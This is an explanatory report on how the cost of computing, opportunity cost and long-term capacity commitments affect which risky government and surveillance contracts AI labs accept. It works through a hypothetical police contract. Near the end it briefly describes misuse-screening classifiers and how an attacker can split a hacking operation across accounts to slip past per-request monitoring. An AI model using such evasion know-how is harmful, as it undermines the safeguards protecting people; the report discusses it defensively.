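# How the cost of running AI models affects which risky uses labs accept or refuse

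## How AI labs sell model use and decide whom to serve

AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop large AI models and earn money mainly by running them for customers. Every answer uses computing power that the lab has to own or rent, and labs often have less of it than their customers want. Decisions about which customers to serve therefore involve cost as well as ethics, and outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart.

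Suppose that a national police agency asks a lab to have its model read a hundred million private conversations a day and write a short summary of each. The contract would be among the largest the lab has ever signed. The lab declines, and its chief executive cites civil liberties. At the time, the lab's existing customers are complaining about usage limits and its researchers are waiting for chips. The lab may have refused on principle, because it was short of chips, or for both reasons, and the executives themselves may not know what they would have done with chips to spare. A refusal on principle will probably hold next year, but if the shortage was the reason, the agency need only wait until the lab's next data centre opens. Similarly, a lab with idle chips may accept work that it would have turned down in a busier year.

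### Tokens and the cost of an answer

Labs measure and price model use in tokens, which are small units of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that one token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, and that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. Images also count as tokens.

Input tokens are what the customer sends, including the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model writes in reply. Output usually costs several times as much per token as input, because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to produce output tokens one at a time, with a separate round of computation for each.

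Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens; the previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, and a much smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at 20 cents and $1.20. These sums are small for a single user, but the police agency would pay nearly $900 million a year at the Fable 5.2 price. That estimate assumes each conversation is as long as a web page and each summary is 75 words, which would cost about $2 million a day for input and $400,000 a day for output.

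Each use of an AI model occupies chips and draws electricity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that a lab therefore spends more on serving customers as it wins more of them, and that it often has to buy the capacity before it knows how many will come. With ordinary software such as a word processor, once the program is written, another copy costs the company almost nothing, and a customer who types all day costs no more than one who never opens it.

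Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. Training, the earlier process that creates the model, also takes enormous amounts of computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which draws on the prospectus the company filed before its stock market listing. The larger figure covers all kinds of research, not just training, but it shows that labs also need chips for their own work. Much of the hardware can do either job, and a lab that turns a customer away may want the capacity for its own next model.

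The list price is what the customer pays before any discount. The serving cost is what the lab pays for the computing behind the answer, and outsiders can rarely see it for a particular customer. Company totals give only a rough idea of the scale. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion.

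### Forms of sale

Most revenue, at least at Anthropic, comes from customers who pay by the token. Kahn attributed about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 to business customers who pay according to use. Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Because revenue rises with serving cost under this arrangement, a lab normally welcomes heavy users if it has enough chips to serve them.

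Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so the lab earns the same whether a customer asks ten questions or ten thousand. Labs protect themselves with usage limits. In April 2026, Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand, and Axios found that paying customers were hitting those limits and experiencing outages.

Labs also charge according to how long the customer can wait. Anthropic and OpenAI both take 50% off input and output prices for batch work, in which the customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later. This work is useful to a lab because it can be run when the lab's chips would otherwise be less busy. Customers who want faster answers pay more, and the fast mode of Fable 5.2 costs double the standard rate. A program that reads stored messages doesn't need instant answers, and a batch discount would cut the police agency's bill to about $440 million a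 year.

Large customers seldom pay the list price. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case. Kahn reports that the company has also tried to move businesses into non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. Such contracts give the lab some assurance that it will use the capacity it has already ordered.

Governments have had the most unusual terms. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each, a deal it called the first of its kind (GSA, 2025). A dollar would buy 25,000 output tokens of Fable 5.2, about an hour's reading, so OpenAI was clearly not trying to recover its computing costs from that fee. Under a flat licence, each additional question from a civil servant adds to the lab's costs but not to its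 revenue. The next agreement, a 27-month offer starting October 1, 2026, drops the flat fee. GSA says agencies will pay according to use at a 50% discount, so additional questions will bring the lab revenue.

### Usage policies and risky deployments

A usage policy is a lab's published list of what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs, including people who use Claude through a cloud provider or a reseller. It forbids developing weapons, breaking into computer systems without the owner's authorization, and tracking people without their consent, including through facial recognition and predictive policing. It allows other uses, which it calls "high-risk", under certain conditions. For instance, a bank may use Claude to help decide on loans if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant knows that AI was involved.

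OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, cover many of the same uses but have different rules for governments. Customers may use OpenAI's services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence only if the company has reviewed and approved the use. OpenAI may also exempt a particular partner from other restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards.

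Contracts can change these general rules for one customer. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, announced under an earlier version of its policy, described exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis while the other restrictions stayed in place. The current policy still allows tailored government contracts if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. Contracts can also state limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says its work with the Pentagon excludes mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. This is OpenAI's own summary, and the contract's wording may be narrower or wider. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over restrictions of this kind.

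These lists cover more than dangerous uses. Anthropic's policy, for example, also rules out spam, plagiarism and erotic chat. This report uses the narrower term *risky deployment* for a use with a substantial chance of serious harm to people who are neither the lab nor its customer and who had no say in the sale. The police agency's plan is a clear example, since the harm would fall on the people whose conversations the model reads. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without human authorization is another.

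Help with military targeting is a borderline case. A model might sort through aerial images and suggest which buildings hold weapons, while an officer decides whether to strike. People outside the contract may die as a result, but better analysis may also spare others whom a hurried officer would have hit by mistake. In its Principles for National Security Partnerships, OpenAI does not exclude targeting as a category. It calls for "heightened scrutiny" where a system automates substantial parts of the process, and it accepts that appropriate human judgment need not mean a human decision on every action. Anthropic's general policy forbids customers to develop or operate software for targeting, fire control or engagement, though a tailored contract could in principle change that. The two labs have made similar public commitments but set different limits on targeting, and neither position is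 obviously wrong.

### Who decides

A large deployment usually starts with sales staff, because a customer who wants a special price or more capacity than the highest standard tier allows has to go through them. Policy and legal staff write the usage policy and negotiate any exceptions. Safety staff test models before release and watch for abuse afterwards. At Anthropic, the Safeguards Team monitors use, and the company may warn a customer it suspects of a violation, or slow, suspend or end their access.

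Little is public about how these groups settle disagreements. OpenAI promises a "set process" for national security work, in which past decisions build up into something like case law, but it does not say who decides. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), explains that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors are therefore supposed to weigh money and ethics together, so there is little reason to expect each of their refusals to have a single motive.

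Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude to their own cloud customers. Anthropic's rules still apply when another company sells the model. For example, Anthropic's 2025 terms for US government buyers who go through the reseller Carahsoft allow customers to use the service only in compliance with the Usage Policy. The same three cloud companies rent Anthropic much of its computing power, hold stakes in it, compete with it and buy its models. Forlini notes a warning in the prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first. A lab may therefore turn down a customer because of a shortage that began with another company's decision.

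### Four decisions that look alike

When a customer does not get what it asked for, the lab may have withheld the model, refused the customer, forbidden the use, or rationed access through prices or rate limits.

Withholding a model means keeping it, or some of its abilities, from general sale. Security teams have to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use the advanced hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2. People still disagree about whether Anthropic restricted the first Mythos model's release because the model was dangerous or because the company lacked capacity. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, but when its safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, the system often passes the question to a less capable model.

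A lab refuses a customer when it will not deal with that buyer for any purpose. Anthropic does not serve customers outside its list of supported regions. OpenAI reserves the right to narrow, suspend or end a government partnership if the partner's conduct persistently conflicts with OpenAI's principles.

A lab that forbids one use can still sell to the same customer for other uses. Anthropic says its policy does not categorically exclude any industry. Under that policy, a police force may use Claude for legal research but not for predictive policing.

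Labs ration capacity without judging the buyer or the purpose. Anthropic sorts its developer customers into three standard tiers, Start, Build and Scale, each with a higher limit on the number of requests than the last. Customers who need more have to negotiate a higher limit. High prices have a similar effect, since scarce capacity goes to the customers willing to pay the most for it.

The invented lab's refusal could be any of the last three. If the lab would sell the police agency a translation service, it has forbidden a use. If it would not sell the agency anything, it has refused a customer. If it would run the whole surveillance program at three times the price, it has only rationed its service, even if its chief executive cited civil liberties. Outsiders seldom learn what a lab would have done on other terms, and the signs they can observe are sometimes ambiguous. For example, slower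 service doesn't always indicate suspicion, because Anthropic slows down customers it suspects of breaking the rules but also limits the request rates of customers who have done nothing wrong.

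## When serving a customer costs more than it earns

A contract can bring in more money than its computing costs and still leave the lab worse off if other customers would have paid more for the same chips. The lab may also benefit from a contract that looks unprofitable if the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

The serving cost is therefore only part of the calculation. The opportunity cost of capacity is what the same computing would have earned, or been worth to the lab, in its best other use. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the lab owes money for computing even if it doesn't use it. Airlines face similar costs. An extra passenger adds a little to the fuel bill and may take a seat that someone else would have paid more for, but the airline owes the lease on the aircraft even if it flies empty.

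### A rule for accepting a contract

Analysts usually measure large amounts of computing by the electrical power it draws, in megawatts. Over one year, a contract leaves the lab better off if

**R > S + (k × v) + F + H**

- *R* is the revenue from the contract.
- *S* is the serving cost, counting only money the lab would save by refusing.
- *k* is the number of megawatts the contract occupies.
- *v* is what one megawatt would be worth in its best other use, minus any computing cost which that use would add.
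- *F* is the fixed cost of the deal, such as lawyers, security reviews and custom engineering, which stays the same however many questions the customer asks.
- *H* is the expected loss from harm, meaning the chance that the use goes wrong multiplied by the damage if it does.

A lab's values affect the rule through H. Lawsuits, resignations and lost customers cost money, so even a lab that cared only about profit would count them. A lab that also cares about people outside the contract will also count harm that would never cost it money. Nobody can calculate H precisely, and two executives at the same lab may estimate it very differently.

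### A worked contract

Suppose computing costs a lab $12 million per megawatt a year, and ordinary customers pay $50 million a year for what a megawatt produces. A government agency offers $200 million a year to use 10 megawatts. To keep the arithmetic simple, F and H are zero for now.

Computing for the agency costs the lab $120 million, so the lab's books will show a profit of $80 million. But if the lab has no spare chips, it has to turn away ordinary customers who would have paid $500 million for the same 10 megawatts. Serving them would have cost the same $120 million and earned a profit of $380 million, so the lab is $300 million worse off than if it had refused the agency. The agency would have to pay $500 million to match the ordinary customers.

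Now suppose the agency and its plans are the same, but demand has fallen short and the 10 megawatts are idle under a take-or-pay commitment. The lab owes the $120 million either way, so S is zero. No other customer wants the chips, so v is also zero, and the whole $200 million is gain.

In many real cases, the agency's work will use some computing that was idle and some that was serving ordinary customers. If the lab has already paid for the computing, each megawatt it takes from those customers costs it $50 million in lost revenue. The lab then breaks even on the agency's offer when four of the 10 megawatts come from those customers and the other six were idle.

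When the lab has idle chips, it has a financial reason to refuse the agency only if it estimates the expected cost of harm, H, at more than $200 million. If its executives see a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost the company $2 billion, H is $100 million, which halves the gain from using the idle chips but does not remove it. When its chips are fully used, the lab has a financial reason to refuse even if it estimates H at zero.

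The $300 million loss is probably too high because it assumes average revenue of $50 million per megawatt, and a lab that had to displace someone would start with its least profitable work. If that was batch work sold at half price, the 10 megawatts would have brought in $250 million, and the agency's contract would lose only $50 million. Some displaced customers would also wait rather than leave. But a business that finds the service unreliable may take all its work to a competitor, and the lab would then lose more than a year's revenue from a few megawatts.

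### Do labs lose money on every token?

Some skeptics of the AI business believe that labs lose money on every token they sell. If that were true, most contracts would cost more to serve than they earn, and labs would have a financial reason to turn away even harmless customers.

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to its October 2026 prospectus. That was about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, which leaves a serving margin of 85%. These figures do not support the claim that serving customers costs more than it earns. Palazzolo drew the same conclusion in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

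The claim was closer to the truth a year earlier. Kahn reported that Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose about fourteenfold. Working backwards from those increases gives roughly $1 billion in serving costs and about $1.2 billion in revenue for the first half of 2025, or between 85 and 90 cents of cost for each dollar earned.

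OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave some in Dwarkesh's podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He believes that OpenAI once served GPT-4 at a loss, even before research costs, and that GPT-5.6 brings in far more than its computing costs. If he is right, both labs have gone from thin or negative serving margins to large ones.

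Whatever its average margin, a lab can still lose money on some customers, such as federal agencies with $1 licences or subscribers who use up every allowance. But the margin on customers who pay by the token is wide enough to allow large discounts. At 15 cents per dollar of the full price, serving the police agency from the previous section would cost about $130 million a year, so the lab would make money even at the $440 million batch price, provided it had spare chips.

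### Why a profitable service can belong to an unprofitable company

Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 despite its serving margin, mainly because it spent $9.7 billion on research computing.

The $9.7 billion may be too high for computing alone. Adding the serving cost brings the total to $12.1 billion for the half-year, of which $5.6 billion fell in the second quarter. That would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, slightly more than all of Anthropic's operating expenses in that quarter, salaries included. The $9.7 billion therefore probably includes some research spending other than computing, though computing for research must still have cost far more than serving customers.

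Anthropic's spending on computing, for both research and serving customers, has fallen sharply relative to its revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, calculated that the company spent about $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It made an operating profit of $974 million in that later quarter.

Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, of $567 million, according to its amended November prospectus. Revenue reached $17 billion and the computing bill rose to $9.9 billion. That was about 58 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, plus $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation matching program, as quoted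 by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It said the short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Even without the donation charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

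This matters for the rule because a lab that is short of chips has to serve its next large customer with the next megawatt it can get. If the lab rents that megawatt on a short-term contract, S can be well above the average in its accounts.

Outsiders' estimates of a lab's margin also depend on which computing they count. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That is about half the serving margin, but fairly close to the 52% left after all computing costs.

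### Revenue per megawatt

The prices in the worked contract come from Patel, an analyst, who told Dwarkesh that computing usually costs a lab $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year and that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. These are estimates that neither lab has confirmed. They also varied during the conversation, and at one point Patel put the labs' current revenue at $30 million to $40 million per megawatt.

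A rough check against Anthropic's accounts suggests the estimates are about the right size. Patel thinks the company started 2026 with just under 2 gigawatts (2,000 megawatts) of computing capacity and will end it with more than 5, so it may have averaged about 4 gigawatts in the third quarter. At an annual rate, its computing bill for that quarter would be about $10 million per megawatt of total capacity, and its revenue $17 million. Patel believes 40% of the computing goes to customers, which would put revenue at about $42 million for each megawatt that serves them. The first-half accounts suggest the share is closer to a fifth, which would make that figure higher still.

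SpaceX, which also develops AI models, built data centres before it had tenants for them. According to Patel, it could then charge Anthropic and Google between $25 million and $40 million per megawatt for short-term capacity. At $25 million, the lab in the example could rent 10 extra megawatts for the agency without displacing other customers, but it would pay $250 million for computing and lose $50 million on the contract. If ordinary customers were still waiting, it would do better to use the rented chips for them too.

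Patel's figures also show that a 10-megawatt contract is small. A lab that adds more than 3 gigawatts a year adds over 8 megawatts a day, so the contract would take up little more than one day's growth. The police agency's program would need about 18 megawatts if a megawatt earned $50 million. A chip shortage can make such a contract much less profitable than the alternatives, but a lab of this size could almost always find the capacity if it wanted to. When an executive says the company "could not" serve a customer for lack of chips, that usually means it had better uses for them.

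### Research as a rival use

Serving customers who pay by the token is only one of those uses. Along with the revenue from other customers, v includes the value of the lab's own research and of its staff's use of the models, but no one outside the lab can look up that value on a price list.

In a May 2026 interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best, *Anthropic's CFO on Compute, Scaling to $30B ARR*, finance chief Krishna Rao said Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of computing for developing models and will not go below it, even if that makes customers harder to serve. For computing above that minimum, teams meet to discuss what each would do with more and what return it would bring. Rao added that if employees stopped using Anthropic's models, "we could serve billions of dollars of revenue with that compute", according to Sozai's transcript, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute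 Commitment*. The company gives up this revenue because its models help build their successors.

Rao said that Anthropic may use the same chip to serve customers in the morning and to develop models in the afternoon or evening. At a lab that gives its spare hours to researchers, even the police agency's discounted batch work would therefore take computing time from research.

For this reason Rao does not think of computing as a variable cost, one that rises and falls with each customer. The chips available in a given month depend on orders the company may have placed a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion, and Rao said no comparable amount of new computing arrived in that period. If Rao is right, S is close to zero for most contracts in the short run, because the lab will pay for the chips whether or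 not it takes the contract, and the calculation depends almost entirely on v.

Rao's account also makes the 85% serving margin slightly weaker evidence. When the same chip is used both to serve customers and to do research, accountants have to decide how to divide its cost between the two, and a different division would produce a different margin. But serving costs would have to be nearly seven times as high as Anthropic reported to turn the margin into a loss.

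Patel goes further than Rao and expects labs to give customers a shrinking share of their computing, even though each megawatt used to serve customers is earning more. Patel thinks a lab that believes it is close to much more capable AI will put its profits into research. Patel estimates that about 50% of a lab's computing goes to experiments, 10% to building the models it will release, and 40% to customers. The first stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, and the company had far more than that.

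Dwarkesh objected that shareholders might not accept this. At $100 million of annual revenue per megawatt, a lab with 20 gigawatts would give up $200 billion a year by moving another tenth of its computing from customers to research. Patel replied that executives and boards would still choose research because they expect it to be worth more eventually. Anthropic's shareholders would find it hard to stop them. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors.

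Research can use almost any amount of computing, so a lab can truthfully say that all its chips are busy whenever it wants to refuse a customer. When asked how fast Anthropic could use a sudden windfall of chips, Rao said it would deploy them very rapidly. But the least promising experiments may be worth very little, far less than $50 million per megawatt, in which case a lab would lose almost nothing by dropping them for a customer. Only the lab's own staff could judge what those experiments are worth, and they might disagree.

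### When the lab has already paid for the capacity

Take-or-pay commitments give a lab more reason to accept a customer, because it has to pay for the computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Sean described the terms of Anthropic's three largest cloud contracts, which require it to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract, but only for capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver.

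Press reports give very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to pay, mainly because they count different things. Some cover only cloud services, while others include leases on chips and data centres. For example, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) counted only leases that had not yet begun. The total also grew as the company signed more deals. The latest figure comes from a November 10 amendment, covered in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

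| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only |
| $321.4 billion | Global Data Center Hub | Leases signed by June 30, 2026 that had not started |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing from all the main suppliers, without chip leases |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion in computing deals, plus $125–150 billion for extra capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
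| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing and chip leases together |
| About $800 billion | Parekh | Computing deals added up by supplier, including chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases in the November 2 filing, nearly all for computing and infrastructure |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations in the November 10 filing |

The actual total could exceed even the largest of these figures. Sean notes that the November 2 obligations leave out the extra Google capacity for 2028 to 2031, which may cost another $125 billion to $150 billion.

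Some of the money is also less firmly committed than the rest. Kahn's $475 billion includes SpaceX, and Forlini reported that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. According to InterCapital, the original SpaceX contract cost $1.25 billion a month but allowed either side to leave with 90 days' notice. Unless later deals removed that clause, Anthropic could cancel part of the total within a few months, and SpaceX could take the chips back.

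The near-term bill is a better guide to the pressure on Anthropic. EconoTimes put that bill at $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. But the company also had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Kahn reported that at the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had not yet delivered. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

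A lab in this position has a reason to fill its chips with whatever work it can find. A risky contract that pays little per megawatt becomes attractive once S is zero and no better customer is waiting. Long contracts are especially attractive because they match the lab's own long obligations. The pressure to fill chips starts only when suppliers deliver the capacity, so the same lab can be short of chips now and have too many in two years. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity while signing leases for data centres that had not yet opened.

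Research weakens this pressure but does not remove it. A lab can always give spare chips to its researchers, so the chips never have to sit idle. But experiments bring in no revenue to cover the cloud bill, and Rao warned that "if you buy too much compute, you go out of business." A company that is running out of cash may value a paying customer above a promising research idea.

A lab with spare capacity could also cut its prices, which attracts ordinary customers as well as risky ones. Rao said that when Anthropic made its Opus models cheaper, use rose far more than the company had expected. A lab could instead rent the chips to someone else, as SpaceX did. At $25 million per megawatt, the 10 idle megawatts in the example contract would bring in $250 million, which is more than the agency offered. The lab would then have a financial reason to refuse the agency even if it had no customers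 of its own for the chips, as long as its suppliers allowed it to sublet them.

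## What makes government and high-risk contracts more or less attractive

The agency in the worked contract paid a fixed sum, used ordinary data centres and needed no special supervision. Few real government customers are that simple. They pay unusual prices, keep some data on separate networks and may not let the lab monitor how they use its models. Each difference changes a term in the decision rule.

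### One-dollar licences

Before OpenAI's August 2025 offer of $1 per agency, federal agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $191 per user a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year. Anthropic matched the $1 offer a week later, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Google then charged 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents, prices still listed in GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" means "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI).

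The labs' actual cost in the deals was computing, and they have not said how much they spent. GSA puts the government's savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, but that figure measures the discount, and agencies would probably not have bought licences for 3.5 million employees at the full price.

For a rough estimate, suppose a civil servant asks 20 questions on each of 230 working days, each using 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At the Fable 5.2 price, that comes to about $130 a year. If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as it did for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the lab spends about $19 a year on that person's use. At Anthropic's 2025 ratio of 85 to 90 cents, it would spend more than $110. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reported that OpenAI has over a million users in federal, state and local government. A million such users would cost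 a lab between $19 million and about $115 million a year.

The labs also limited how much these offers could cost them. OpenAI offered unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days, according to MeriTalk. The reseller Carahsoft restricted the $1 Claude offer to the Haiku and Sonnet models, which are smaller and cheaper than Anthropic's Opus line.

A lab that sells a year's service for a dollar must expect to benefit in other ways. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the lab benefits because staff build their projects around one product and then find it tedious to switch, which leaves the agency with less bargaining power when the discount ends, FedScoop reported. OpenAI described much the same effect more favorably, saying the program had "helped jump-start partnerships" with dozens of federal organizations. OpenAI's *Providing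 ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) also tied the offer to the Trump administration's AI plans. A lab has good reason to want the government's goodwill, since the government is both a large customer and a regulator.

So far, agencies seem to have kept more bargaining power at renewal than Tillipman predicted. Besides the 50% discount on ChatGPT, which comes with no access fee or minimum spend, they now get 40% off Claude tokens until January 2029, according to GSA. But an agency that uses these tools heavily may now pay millions of dollars instead of one dollar. Google, xAI and Perplexity are keeping their offers of less than a dollar until February or March 2027. GSA has also started charging for USAi, the government's own AI platform, which FedScoop reported had been free.

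The switch to per-token payment may matter more to the labs than the size of the discount, because large jobs now add to *R* as well as to *S*. At Anthropic's average serving cost, the lab spends about 25 cents on computing for each dollar an agency pays at 40% off. A government program that reads millions of documents was once a burden but is now good business, provided the lab has spare chips. In a chip shortage, a megawatt that earns $50 million from customers at full price would earn only $30 million from the agency.

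A contract with no minimum spend is less attractive to a lab with take-or-pay commitments. A lab might accept a lower price, or a use it had doubts about, in return for a guaranteed minimum over several years.

### Heavy use and work that can wait

Heavy use is a problem for the lab mainly when the customer pays a flat fee. If an employee on the old $191 licence had an AI agent read 10 million tokens of case files a day, the input alone would cost $18,400 over a working year at the Fable 5.2 price. Even if the lab's own cost were only 15% of that price, it would spend about $2,800 on a customer who paid $191. That would wipe out its profit from about 15 colleagues who each ask 20 questions a day.

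A contract is much more attractive to a lab if the customer pays by the token and can wait. Demand from office workers falls at night, but the lab pays for its chips around the clock. Suppose customers use 1,000 megawatts of chips during the day but only 500 for eight hours at night. The police agency's program needs about 18 megawatts if it runs all day, or 54 if the lab fits it into those eight hours. The idle chips could run nine programs of that size. If they would otherwise sit unused, almost all of the $440 million batch price would be gain.

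In practice, *v* is rarely zero at night, because researchers want the spare hours and a lab with customers on several continents has a smaller dip in demand. But it is likely to be much lower at night than at the busiest time of day, which is why labs can afford to sell batch work at half price. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes Anthropic's warning that if it overestimates demand, it could be left paying for expensive, underused infrastructure. In that situation, it would welcome bulk work at any hour.

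Much intelligence work can wait until a lab has spare chips. An analyst looking for patterns in last month's messages or bank transfers loses little if the results arrive the next morning. Camera footage costs far more to process than text, but an agency can store that too. A unit defending a base against drones, however, needs answers within seconds and can't tell the lab in advance when it will need them. The lab would have to keep chips ready or interrupt other customers' work, and either would be expensive. Reading a whole population's stored messages is some of the easiest work to schedule, so its high volume is a poor reason to expect a lab to refuse mass surveillance.

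### Separate networks and security approval

Federal security rules limit which data centres a lab can use to serve the government. GSA requires cloud providers to have, or be in the process of getting, authorization from FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services. Claude for Government supports work at FedRAMP High, the strictest level for unclassified data, according to MeriTalk.

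Security approval is mostly a fixed cost, *F* in the rule, so it matters less for a large contract. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four labs in 2025. If approval and custom engineering cost $50 million, they would take a quarter of the revenue from a $200 million contract, but only 2.5% from a $2 billion one. A lab also pays most of this cost on its first government contract, because GSA advises agencies to build on security approvals that other agencies have already granted. Later contracts therefore look cheaper, whether or not they are risky.

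Classified work needs separate networks, and often hardware that the lab can't use for other customers when demand is low. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and separate infrastructure for sensitive defense and intelligence data is reportedly worth tens of billions more (Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*). These sums cover far more than AI, and the cost of hosting one model on a classified network doesn't seem to be public.

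The lab's profit depends heavily on how much the agency uses the hardware. At the prices in the worked contract, 10 dedicated megawatts cost $120 million a year. They would earn $500 million if the agency used them as fully as ordinary customers use the lab's other chips. If the agency used them only 30% as much, revenue would fall to $150 million and profit to $30 million. The lab would lose money below 24%, or below 48% if the agency also had a 50% discount. A government can solve this problem by paying a fixed sum for the capacity or by supplying the hardware itself.

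Hardware that is already in place makes further contracts more attractive. Chips on a classified network can't easily serve the lab's ordinary customers, so their *v* is close to zero even when the lab is short of chips everywhere else. If the lab refuses a new use that would run on spare capacity there, a general chip shortage is a poor explanation for the refusal. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon had certified Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems by March 2026, so both companies had already incurred at least some of the fixed cost of entry.

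### Screening for misuse

Labs check requests and answers for signs of misuse with programs called classifiers, which also need computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which described Anthropic's first such system, put the extra computing at 23.7%. For the 10-megawatt contract, that would mean another 2.4 megawatts, which would cost the lab $28 million in computing, or nearly $120 million in lost revenue if it had to take the chips from other customers. The system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

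The 2025 paper presented these costs as modest. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The newer version adds only about 1% to the computing needed, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It saves computing by checking in two steps. First, a probe that takes very little computing checks the main model's activations, the numbers the model already computes while producing an answer. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier, which checks both sides of the conversation. For the 10-megawatt contract, a 1% overhead is a tenth of a megawatt, or $1.2 million a year.

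At that price, the computing cost of screening is not a serious reason to turn down a customer, or to drop the safeguard for a customer who dislikes it. But the 1% is an estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4, and the published tests covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Unlawful surveillance is harder to recognise, because a detective's request to summarise a stranger's messages looks much the same with or without a warrant. A lab would need to pay lawyers and investigators to tell the difference, and cheaper chips would not reduce that expense.

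### Customers who forbid monitoring

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker can split a hacking operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic therefore started keeping prompts and answers for 30 days when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

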